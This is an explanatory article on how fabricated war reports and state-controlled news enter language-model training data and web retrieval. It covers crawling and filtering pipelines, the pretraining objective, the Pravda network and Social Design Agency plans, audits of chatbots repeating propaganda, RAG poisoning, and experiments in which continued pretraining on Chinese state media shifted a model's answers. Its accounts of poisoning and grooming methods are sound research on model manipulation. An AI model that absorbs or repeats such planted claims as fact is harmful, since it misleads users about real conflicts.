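# How fabricated media about current events affects what AI models learn as fact

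## How a false war report can enter a model's training

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, much of it from the public web. The web also carries false reports about current events, including many about wars, such as accounts of battles that never happened, AI-generated footage of explosions, and old photographs with new captions. A model that learns from those pages may later state the falsehoods as fact to people who never visited the pages.

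Researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat false claims from Kremlin-linked sources. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard suspected "LLM grooming", which means publishing false or slanted material in bulk so that language models will absorb or cite it. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues gave four chatbots 13 prompts based on Kremlin-linked claims and found that 5% of the answers supported the false claim.

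Not all misleading material is false in the same way. Fabricated media present an invented event or statement as real. Miscaptioned media are genuine pictures or recordings with a false date, place or description. Slanted reporting can consist entirely of accurate statements and still mislead through what it selects and how it arranges it. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) gives an example from the police shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson. Eight posts described the release of surveillance footage, the turn of media attention to Brown's character, and complaints of bias. All five model agents that received the posts endorsed the conclusion that the police were running a smear campaign, which the posts implied but did not establish. (The posts were in the agents' prompts. Nobody trained a model on them.)

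Real reports can mix accurate and false information. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts reported more than 180 arson arrests in New South Wales. According to *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), police took legal action against 183 people in that period and charged 24 over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. The number in the posts was about right, but the claim that it counted arson arrests was false, so checking only the number would have missed the error.

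### From a post to a training set

Suppose that in November 2025 an anonymous channel reports that a missile has hit the hospital in Port Maren, an imaginary place, and killed forty people. The missile actually hit an empty warehouse. Few journalists are nearby, so the subject is a data void, a topic on which reliable pages are scarce and unreliable ones can dominate.

Other sites copy the report. An article in Lawfare describes how operations such as Storm-1516, a Russian influence campaign, pass a story through layers of fringe outlets until it appears in ordinary search results and its origin is hard to see. Readers may also paste the report into comment sections. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulates this route from start to finish.

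Web crawlers then visit the site. Common Crawl, the largest public web crawl, releases roughly two billion items a month, and AI companies also run their own crawlers. Whether a crawler captures the story depends partly on how the site is built. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), notes that the Pravda sites publish sitemaps, which list their pages for crawlers. Glassbridge, a pro-China network, built its sites so that the article text loads only when a browser runs a script. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so it archived the pages without their text.

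Developers usually keep the next steps secret, but *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives counts for most of them. The model's developers started with 252.6 billion crawled documents. Software first extracted the main text from each page and discarded the code around it. This step can also lose metadata, such as the publication date. *CORTEX* (2026) compares extraction pipelines and reports that four widely used ones (FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC) extract no metadata. The training text of the Port Maren article may therefore have no date unless the body of the article states one.

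Rule-based filters then removed spam and adult sites, documents of extreme length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English, leaving 38.8 billion documents. None of these rules tests whether a page is true, so a fluent 600-word article about a hospital strike passes all of them even if it is false, unless its site is on the blocklist.

Removing duplicates cut the collection again, to 9.7 billion documents. Exact copies made up 67% of the pool. *CuraWeb* (2026), which started from 184.9 billion documents, kept only 22.4% after the same step. For near-identical pages, the Olmo developers kept the copy with the latest crawl date. So thirty verbatim reposts of the Port Maren story would shrink to one, which might not be the original. Thirty rewritten versions, which language models can now produce with little effort, could all remain, because this kind of matching compares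 wording, not meaning.

Finally, the developers scored the remaining pages for quality. They trained a classifier using chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations as good examples and ordinary web text as bad ones, so the score measures how closely a page resembles a helpful answer. They then discarded low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. Some developers do try to score truth. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) lists factual accuracy among the qualities rated in every document. But it's hard to see how such a score could catch the Port Maren story if the scorer has no reliable account of that night to compare it with. Most planted text never reaches the training data (Graf and colleagues estimate that a comment has a 0.13% chance of inclusion), but in a corpus of billions of pages, a small chance can still leave many planted documents.

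### What the training objective rewards

The surviving text now goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, so as to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) states the objective formally: choose the weights $\theta$ that maximize

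$$\sum_i \log p_\theta(\text{text}_i),$$

where the probability of each text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

Suppose 100 surviving passages contain the words "the missile that struck Port Maren hit the", followed by "hospital" in 60 of them and "warehouse" in 40. The penalty on each passage is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that appeared.

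| Probability of "hospital" | Probability of "warehouse" | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.42 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

The penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match each account's share of the text, regardless of what the missile really hit. Of the three models, the one that strongly favors the true account has the highest penalty, because only a minority of the text gives that account.

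False reports affect a model more when they repeat the same claim. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyzes a case where a share $\rho$ of texts is true and the rest name an answer at random from a list of $A$ possibilities. It shows that a model that ignores any clue to a text's reliability should give the true answer a probability of $\rho + (1-\rho)/A$. If 40% of pages correctly name the warehouse and the rest choose at random among ten buildings, including the warehouse, the model should give the warehouse a probability of 0.46 and each wrong building 0.06. Independent mistakes are spread across many answers, so the true answer can remain the most likely even when mistakes outnumber accurate reports. Copies of a single invented story all raise the probability of the same false answer.

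*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests whether training favors true statements even when false ones are equally frequent. Small models were trained on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely reproduced frequencies would give the correct solution a 50% share of the probability. When the errors were random, that share reached 59.0% in a model with 86 million weights, while smaller models showed no preference. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the main experiments found no preference for the truth at any size, though models did favor the correct solution over one false rule that was constructed differently. The percentages probably don't carry over to news, since these were tiny models doing arithmetic. Still, a false war story that thirty sites tell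 in the same way looks more like a consistent false rule than like random error.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" for this problem. Large corpora contain many factual errors, and base models, which have only been through pretraining, may replicate them. Kalai and colleagues note that later training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. This training includes instruction tuning, which turns the base model into an assistant using examples of good answers. The Port Maren story is too obscure to be a common misconception, so probably no one wrote an example to correct it. General habits of caution might still help. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, instruction tuning on clean data weakened a planted preference, with a larger effect in larger models.

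### The question a year later

In November 2026, a user asks an assistant what happened in Port Maren the year before. What the model can answer without looking anything up depends on its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic's documentation page for the model released on September 1, 2026, gives a cutoff of June 2026, and Anthropic lists the same month for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. Either model could have learned about Port Maren from pages published over seven months.

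A model's training cutoff is approximate. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5's knowledge is most extensive and reliable through May 2026, but the company's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for that model mentions data collected as late as July. *Dated Data* (2024) found that new Common Crawl releases hold a lot of old text, so a model's knowledge of a given subject may also stop well before the stated date. Outsiders can estimate the cutoff by testing a model on recent events, as *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) does. If the cutoff falls between a false war report and its correction, the model learns only the false report.

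The assistant may answer from web pages it looks up when asked, rather than from its weights. Many assistants use this method, called retrieval, which adds the pages' text to the model's input and leaves the weights unchanged. If the Port Maren story arrives this way, the company can fix the problem before the next question by blocking the site. A falsehood in the weights is much harder to remove, and DFRLab even calls a full retrain the only fix.

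Readers often can't tell whether a model's answer came from its weights or from a web search. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied about 14,000 answers from search-enabled models in March and April 2025. According to the models' own logs, 15.6% of the answers involved no website visit, even though search was on. Google's Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers. Perplexity's Sonar visited about ten relevant pages per query but cited only three or four. A missing citation therefore doesn't show that an answer came from the weights. Nor does a citation prove that the model visited the page, since 7% of the citations from OpenAI's GPT-4o models pointed to pages absent from the search logs. Those systems are old now, but better models don't remove the problem, because it comes from incomplete disclosure of sources.

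A model's answer about an event can also draw on hidden instructions. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a passage from the instructions for Claude Opus 5 that describes an event after the model's training cutoff, so that the model won't deny it happened. Willison also reports, based on Claude's description of its own context, that the prompt Anthropic publishes omits the guidelines for web search and citation. A tester who wants to study the weights needs a model with search switched off, preferably one whose setup the tester controls. Alyukov and colleagues used the public web interfaces to see what ordinary users would get.

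### Crawled, trained on, recited, believed

Reports about contaminated models tend to slide between four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

It is easiest to establish that a crawler captured a page, because anyone can search Common Crawl's index, but capture is also the weakest evidence that a model learned from the page. DFRLab found nearly 10,000 archived pages from Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian operation called Doppelgänger, but could not get Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base to reproduce any of them.

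Confirming that a developer trained a model on a particular page requires access to the training data. Olmo's developers publish theirs, but most companies don't. Anthropic's training data summary for Claude Opus 5 confirms the use of Common Crawl, the company's own crawler and more than ten trillion tokens of text, but names no individual news site. *Claude Opus 5* (2026), an evaluation by the AI Accountability Lab, gave the summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 describes the filtering with little more than the words "deduplication and classification".

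When training records are unavailable, researchers can test whether a model recites a text. DFRLab gave Llama the opening of a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The completion is strong evidence that the text was in Llama's training data, though perhaps from a copy published elsewhere. Failure to recite a text is much weaker evidence that it was absent, because a model can learn a claim without memorizing its wording. Results from older models also may not hold for newer ones. Solomon Messing found that current models completed phrases from state-coordinated media at substantially higher rates than models from 2023 and 2024.

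Saying that a model believes a claim means that it asserts the claim, uses it in related reasoning and defends it when challenged. A model can reproduce a claim without believing it. For example, it can complete the RT article and then call it propaganda when asked directly. *Misinformation Without Triggers* separates recall from belief by training models on the bushfire posts and scoring whether they recall the number separately from whether they assert the arson arrests as fact. None of its prompts supplies the false claim, and ten never mention arson.

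A model can also make a false claim without having learned it from a false report. Kalai and colleagues asked a model three times for one researcher's birthday and got three different wrong dates. Models guess, especially about facts that appear rarely in their training text. An assistant that wrongly says the Port Maren strike hit a school may have made that up. If it says the strike hit a hospital and killed forty people, as the fabricated report did, that report is a much more likely source.

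### Where the positions part

DFRLab and NewsGuard see a deliberate effort to corrupt AI systems, and DFRLab holds that it has already reached training data. Alyukov and colleagues think the false answers they observed came mostly from data voids, where a chatbot's search finds little besides false material. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) point to a larger and more ordinary process than either, which they call "institutional influence", in which governments that control their news media shape the supply of text from which models learn. Others focus on the remedy and propose establishing a document's provenance (where it came from, who made it and who has handled it) before relying on its contents, as historians and archivists do. Graf and colleagues suggest building a version of this into filters that give less weight to pages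 where anyone can post.

Much of this disagreement is about factual questions: how much fabricated material gets through the pipeline, how much of its effect remains after instruction tuning, whether false pictures teach models false events as false text can, and whether models learn on their own to discount bad sources. The answers affect whether developers should filter and weight their data by provenance, and how an assistant should talk about a recent event when its evidence is thin.

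## Two explanations for chatbots that repeat war propaganda

Deliberate grooming and data voids are the two main explanations for chatbots that repeat Russian war propaganda, and the remedy depends on the cause. Developers need to clean their training data if propaganda has reached the weights, but doing so would not fix a problem that comes from live search.

### Propaganda written for machines

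The case for deliberate grooming starts with the Pravda network, a group of several hundred websites that pose as news outlets. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, a March 2025 investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, traces the network back to 2014 and describes sites aimed at more than eighty countries and regions. The sites publish little original writing; they collect material from pro-Kremlin sources and machine-translate it.

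The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, published a study of the network in February 2025. The Daily Declaration (2025), an Australian news site, reports that the network has at least 150 domains in at least 46 languages, and that the project estimated it publishes more than 10,000 articles a day, or over 3.6 million a year. The project thought this estimate was probably too low because its sample left out some of the most active sites.

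No human readership could get through that much text. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports the project's conclusion that the network's main goal was probably to manipulate AI systems rather than to reach people. The project inferred this goal from the network's output, but other goals would fit the same output. Machine translation makes an extra article almost free, and a site might publish in bulk to climb ordinary search rankings or to impress its funders.

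Moscow does have a motive, though. According to an article in Riddle, an online journal about Russia, the country has no globally competitive model of its own and can't influence how Western companies build theirs, so its only remaining option is to seed the web with text.

NewsGuard's audit seemed to show that the route works. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, tested ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, on 15 false stories. NewsGuard had identified 207 provably false claims that the network promoted. The chatbots repeated the false stories 33% of the time, which is a high rate for stories most people have never heard.

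But an audit of answers can't show how a story reached the chatbot. NewsGuard's account of grooming covered both training data and the search engines that chatbots use, but much of the later coverage left out search. Meduza wrote in a headline that the network was flooding "training data", and DFRLab wrote that AI tools had incorporated millions of the network's records. The audit's questions about 15 stories could not have established either claim.

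DFRLab and CheckFirst examined Wikipedia, which many developers use for training, as another route for propaganda to reach models. They found 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Almost four-fifths of the links were on the Russian and Ukrainian editions, while the English edition had 133. A footnote link doesn't add the Pravda article to a model's training text, though the text would include the Wikipedia sentence that the link supports. DFRLab counted the links but not how many of those sentences were false.

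Many of those sentences may well be true. The links on Russian Wikipedia mostly support biographies, chronologies and regional politics, and the most cited domain is crimea-news.com, the oldest part of the network. Ukrainian Wikipedia, with 580 links, uses plain words such as "invasion" and documents Russian military losses, an account the Kremlin is unlikely to prefer. DFRLab sees signs of a strategy in the timing and subjects of the links. It seems at least as likely that many editors needed a source for a local event and used the one they could find.

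Citations on X support the grooming explanation even less. Users there can attach corrections called Community Notes to misleading posts, and DFRLab examined 153 notes from between late 2023 and early 2025 that referred to Pravda domains. Most cited the sites to debunk them. About 70 called the content fake or fabricated, and about 110 gave evidence against it. A simple count of links would have recorded all 153 notes as spreading Pravda material.

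### The Social Design Agency files

The best evidence of intent appeared in May 2026. Reporters at Delfi Estonia had obtained internal files that point to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow public relations firm that the US, the UK and the EU have sanctioned for influence campaigns. They shared the files with the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP) and other outlets. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes a planning file called "Projects 2026". One of its eight projects is a "self-filling knowledge base" for Germany, whose database already held more than 200,000 pages.

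These knowledge bases are essentially copies of Wikipedia in which staff rewrite selected articles. The English translation in the Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026* lists monthly targets for the German one. Staff were to edit 100 articles, push them up the search rankings and "train" six AI platforms on them, with a training target of 500. A sister project for Armenia had 50,000 pages and the same targets.

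The plan doesn't define "training." An outside firm can't adjust the weights of a commercial chatbot, so the firm's staff may have meant publishing articles where crawlers would pick them up, or pasting them into conversations. The file shows that someone set a quota for influencing AI platforms, but not whether they had a method that could work.

The files are probably genuine. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, report that European officials and researchers judged them authentic from their content and style. The two Bloomberg reporters also used old domain records to confirm that 42 websites visible in the screenshots had existed. Almost all of these sites shared one Russian internet address that also appears in the files, a match that would be hard to fake. Most of the files carry no company logo, however, and Laine and colleagues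 caution that some may have come from the Russian presidential administration or elsewhere.

There is much less evidence that the plan succeeded. Baker and Bengani found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia set up in January 2026. The sites' internet provider suspended them on June 9. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, doubts that such copies can last without many editors to keep them current. Neither group of reporters describes a chatbot that changed its answers because of these pages.

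The agency's own numbers call for even more caution. The Khodorkovsky blog notes that nobody has independently verified them, and the agency has reasons to inflate them. One internal assessment claimed 86 million views for a fabricated story that President Zelensky had bought his mother apartments in Dubai, but 10 million of those views came from 19 of the project's own contractors. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Western reports of a successful attack on AI would also help justify those budgets.

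### When reliable pages are missing

The idea of a data void comes from research on search engines, and a chatbot that searches the web before answering has the same weakness. Alyukov and colleagues think this weakness matters only when a user asks something very specific about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards then fail.

In the summer of 2026, for example, the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a British nonprofit, asked two models whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Russian state media had announced its capture in July, but mainstream outlets didn't report it because, according to GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), it never happened. In one of its answers, Mistral Large said yes and cited the Russian Ministry of Defense. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to the ministry and added that it had found no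 independent confirmation.

The report of the capture was only weeks old when GDI asked about it, so the models almost certainly found it by searching, and no one had to groom them in advance. When GDI asked Mistral the same question eight times, the answers ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as a settled fact.

Alyukov and colleagues designed their audit to test the grooming explanation against the data-void one. On April 22, 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They ran four separate copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Each prompt asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources.

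Only 21 answers, or 5%, confirmed a false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8%, cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used it to support the claim. Of the other 30, ten presented the Pravda page as one side of "conflicting reports", which still gives it more standing than it deserves. Only one identified the site as an outlet known for disinformation.

All 34 Pravda links came in response to narrow questions on topics with little mainstream coverage, such as claims about American biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues take this as support for the data void explanation, arguing that if grooming had worked, the links should have turned up across all kinds of questions.

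The pattern explains the links better than it explains the false answers. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 Pravda links. Gemini produced none, yet it had the highest rate of confirming false claims, at 13.5% (14 of its 104 answers). Those 14 made up two-thirds of all the false answers in the audit. Of the 21 false answers, 17 cited no Pravda page. Those errors could have come from other websites, the models' weights or guessing, and the audit can't show which.

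Alyukov and colleagues think it unlikely that the chatbots were guessing, but acknowledge that they can't rule it out. Their reasons are that the chatbots didn't invent web addresses, as chatbots often do when making things up, and that several of them made the same mistake on the same question. The second reason is weak because the prompts required a yes or a no, so any chatbots that guessed wrong on the same question would give the same answer.

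The effective sample is also smaller than 416 answers, because copies of the same chatbot tend to agree. The 34 links came from just five pairings of a chatbot with a question, and in three of those, all eight copies of Copilot cited Pravda. One more such question would have raised Copilot's count by eight and the overall rate by almost two percentage points. Alyukov and colleagues call the study preliminary and warn against applying its results to chatbots in general.

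### Why the audits report such different rates

NewsGuard's 33% and the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found measure different things, because the two teams asked different questions and counted different answers as failures.

NewsGuard built its audit entirely from stories spread by the Pravda network. It did not publish the full set of prompts or its scoring rules. According to flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a polemical blog post, NewsGuard confirmed to the Swiss newspaper NZZ that it wrote prompts so that a chatbot had only to agree with a falsehood already in the question. A slight change in wording can avoid this, such as asking whether Zelensky banned the social network Truth Social, which he did not, instead of asking why he banned it.

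Alyukov and colleagues used the second form for every question and mixed obscure claims with famous ones. They took five questions from NewsGuard and wrote eight more, three about widely debunked claims and five about details that appeared only in Pravda stories. Their counts depended heavily on this mix.

| Kind of question | Example | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claim | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 (0%) |
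| Adapted from NewsGuard | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Found only in Pravda stories | Are US laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia? | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

The published figure of 8% depends on the audit's mix of three famous questions and ten narrower ones. With the same chatbots on the same day, an audit of only famous claims would have found no Pravda citations, while one of only obscure claims would have found a rate of 12.5%. None of these figures can be taken as the rate that ordinary users encounter, because nobody knows how often they ask such questions.

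Timing may also have widened the gap. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test about six weeks after NewsGuard's findings made headlines. By then, companies could have blocked some of the sites, and journalists had published pages debunking the stories, which would have partly filled the data voids.

How answers are scored matters as much as which questions are asked. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of grouping answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. GDI's test shows how much the two counts can differ. The test covered only subjects with little or no mainstream coverage and scored 128 answers from each model on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%. But of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers.

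Some audits judge a chatbot by the sources it cites and ignore what it does with them. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on three conflicts and told them to cite their sources. FDD (2026) reported "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of the answers. The most cited sources included Pravda and China Daily, but also Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster. A chatbot that cites an accurate Al Jazeera report would therefore count as spreading propaganda. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted only references to Russian state-controlled outlets. It tested 300 prompts about the invasion of Ukraine and found such references in nearly one in five answers, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*.

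To try to avoid the problem of hand-picked questions, Greene and Shapiro (2026) generated questions automatically from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, the largest of these audits, they put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Even on questions drawn from propaganda, less than 10% of the answers aligned with the Kremlin's narratives, and the rate was lower for questions drawn from ordinary news. When the models presented the Kremlin's view, they challenged it more than half the time.

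Their results also make it hard to name a best or worst chatbot. Gemini cited no Kremlin-linked sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it. This study used far more questions than the two 2025 audits, so it is a better guide to how often chatbots repeat propaganda. It doesn't establish why they do, because a low rate is consistent with both an unsuccessful grooming campaign and a web where data voids are rare.

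### The Demos study and live search

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a study of a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary force, founded it in 2021, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it. The study, *GEO for Geopolitics* by Miller, Perry and Devine, used the foundation to investigate whether hostile states can manipulate what AI systems find and cite. "GEO" stands for generative engine optimization, the commercial practice of designing web pages so that chatbots will use them.

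The researchers took 50 lurid claims from ten of the foundation's articles, including one that Ukraine was putting the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. They turned the claims into prompts in English, French and German and collected about 3,000 answers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral models.

According to *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026), a summary by the report's lead author, 16.6% of the model's answers were the kind the operation was meant to produce. Some of these endorsed a claim, while others merely treated the foundation's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate, so the share that stated a falsehood as fact must be lower. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without warning that the source was under sanctions or illegitimate. According to *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026), 52% rejected or debunked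 the claim in some way.

The study is explicitly about retrieval. Miller calls the technique "RAG poisoning", where RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, and distinguishes it from an attack on training data. The answers cited the foundation's material through 437 different links across a cluster of related sites, which made one source look like many. So many links suggest live search, since a model working from memory would be unlikely to produce that many exact web addresses.

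flyingpenguin objects that the test can't rule out memory, because a model could have learned the foundation's stories in training and then found links to match. That is possible. The researchers could have checked by asking the same questions with search switched off, and the blog says they didn't. So the study offers reasonable evidence that the foundation's pages turn up in chatbots' searches and no evidence about what the models had learned from them.

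The claim that the operation deliberately designed its pages for AI is weaker. The Demos team found that 98% of the pages it checked let AI crawlers extract unlimited text, and it treats one setting in the pages' code, "max-snippet:-1", as a strong sign of targeting. The blog flyingpenguin replies that a standard WordPress plugin adds this setting automatically and that it also appears on Demos's own website. Nilsson-Julien's Euronews article on the study has the same setting in its code, and a setting this common can't show intent.

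The blog also points out that an earlier NewsGuard audit, on Australian election falsehoods, produced the same 16.6% figure, and suggests that the test design might be responsible. Two matching percentages are weak evidence for that, and the companies' objections are stronger. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that the tested model, GPT-4.1 Mini, had been retired and was never used in ChatGPT. Mistral said that the study tested its raw model rather than its finished assistant, which has extra checks. The rates may therefore not apply to the chatbots most people use.

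### Voids that propagandists make

The two explanations are less opposed than their supporters suggest, because an invented event creates its own data void. If no missile hit the hospital in Port Maren, careful reporters will not have described a strike there, so the only detailed accounts will be false. GDI describes voids as blind spots that adversaries can create as well as exploit. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create voids and that a campaign could target specific ones.

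They doubt that the Pravda network targets voids deliberately. It translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the subject, and a campaign aimed at voids would presumably be more selective. That is a fair point about the network's strategy, but it makes little difference to the outcome, because a network that publishes so widely will fill some voids by accident.

It also weakens their main test. They expected a successfully groomed model to link to Pravda on all kinds of questions. But a groomed model would probably handle famous claims well, because its training data would contain thousands of reliable pages about them, and fail on obscure stories that only Pravda published. A model with bad search results would fail on the same stories, so the pattern in the audit fits both explanations.

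Blocking the suspect sites should separate the causes better. GDI tried this with Claude, using a list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block, and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim barely differed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other. The test was too small to show whether these sites were the main cause of the errors. If a larger test gave the same result, it would mean that they were not, and that the more likely causes were other pages that repeated the claims, the wording of the questions or the model's weights.

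Language might also help distinguish the two explanations. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, told Baker and Bengani that English-language chatbots may be able to resist poisoned data, while developers may lack the staff to keep manipulative sources out of training data in smaller languages. Policy Genome, a research project that put seven questions about Russian war narratives to Western, Russian and Chinese models, found that the language of the question affected how likely an answer was to contain propaganda, according to Euronews (2026). But smaller languages also have fewer reliable web pages, so data voids would produce the same result. The differences between large European languages also look small. ISD, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found Russian sources in 12 of 60 results for Spanish and Italian and in 9 of 60 for French and German.

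Most of the concessions on both sides are about the limits of the evidence. Miller distinguishes the Demos findings from attacks on training data, and DFRLab calls its own 2025 check of four chatbots a "simple test". Greene and Shapiro, who think earlier work overstated the danger, still found models that sometimes cited the Pravda network. Alyukov and colleagues say that data voids don't relieve AI companies of responsibility. Their audit also doesn't show that the training data is free of Pravda content. Each chatbot could decide when to search, so a low rate of Pravda links reveals little about what the weights contain. DFRLab's later audit addresses that question more directly by looking for Pravda pages in Common Crawl.

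## The case that state-controlled news shapes models

A government can get its version of events into training data through ordinary publishing, without forgery or a covert network. State outlets publish a great deal of material that repeats official wording, and they rarely charge for it, so web crawlers collect it along with everything else. In a May 2026 *Nature* paper, Waight and colleagues argue that this publishing already affects how commercial models describe governments. Their argument doesn't depend on anyone having intended the effect. The team's article for general readers in Good Authority, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, reports no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence models.

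The paper contains six studies, five on China and one on 37 other countries. The team doesn't consider any one study decisive, but argues that media control is the best explanation for all six results together.

### Chinese state wording in training text

The first study looked for official wording in CulturaX, an open training dataset that is derived from Common Crawl and includes about 189 million Chinese documents. The team started with two collections of what it calls state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

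To compare two documents, the team's software broke each into overlapping sequences of five words and measured how similar the two sets of sequences were. The standard formula for this measure, cosine similarity, is

$$\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}},$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the number of times sequence $i$ occurs in each document. The result is 0 if the documents share no five-word sequence and 1 if they contain the same ones in the same proportions. The team counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. For two documents of equal length with no internal repetition, that means sharing a fifth of their sequences. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs. Among those scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw signs of copying in 86% and the other in 95%.

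About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese portion of CulturaX. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. For soccer and the weather, the share was close to the overall rate.

Most of the matches share only some passages with a state article, and only 12% come from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches include those of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer. Brandon Stewart, a co-author of the paper, calls this "recirculation" in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026). A developer who blocked every official Chinese site would therefore still collect most of the wording.

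The team also reports that state-coordinated text is 41 times as common in the dataset as Chinese Wikipedia. For that figure, the team identified state text by its wording but Wikipedia by its web address, which misses copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. When the team matched both by wording, a fairer comparison, the ratio was still about 12.

The second study tested what commercial models had memorized. The team picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web text, then gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. A phrase counted as memorized if the number of character changes needed to turn the model's ending into the real one was less than 40% of the longer ending's length. The models had memorized between 3% and almost 10% of the state media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

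The state phrases were harder to guess than the ordinary ones, so easy guessing is unlikely to explain why models could complete them. The team checked how many different endings followed each opening in CulturaX, and found only one ending for 44% of the ordinary openings, compared with about 6% of the state openings. But many of the state phrases are slogans that appear in many speeches and reports, so completing one doesn't show that a model trained on any particular article. Stronger evidence comes from a further test, in which models also reproduced some three-sentence passages that the team had picked at random from scripted articles.

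### What further pretraining changed

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The team took Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese, and continued pretraining copies of it on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one copy on scripted news and a second on other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted news by broad topic, year and length. They trained a third on general web text from CulturaX, excluding documents that resembled state-coordinated media. They then instruction-tuned all the copies the same way, mostly in English.

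GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 Chinese-language prompts about China with those of a model that had skipped the extra pretraining. The copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favorable answer in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model answered that it is before the extra training. After 64,000 scripted articles, it answered, "China is a democratic country." The copy trained on other newspaper articles described a hybrid system, and the one trained on general web text still called China autocratic.

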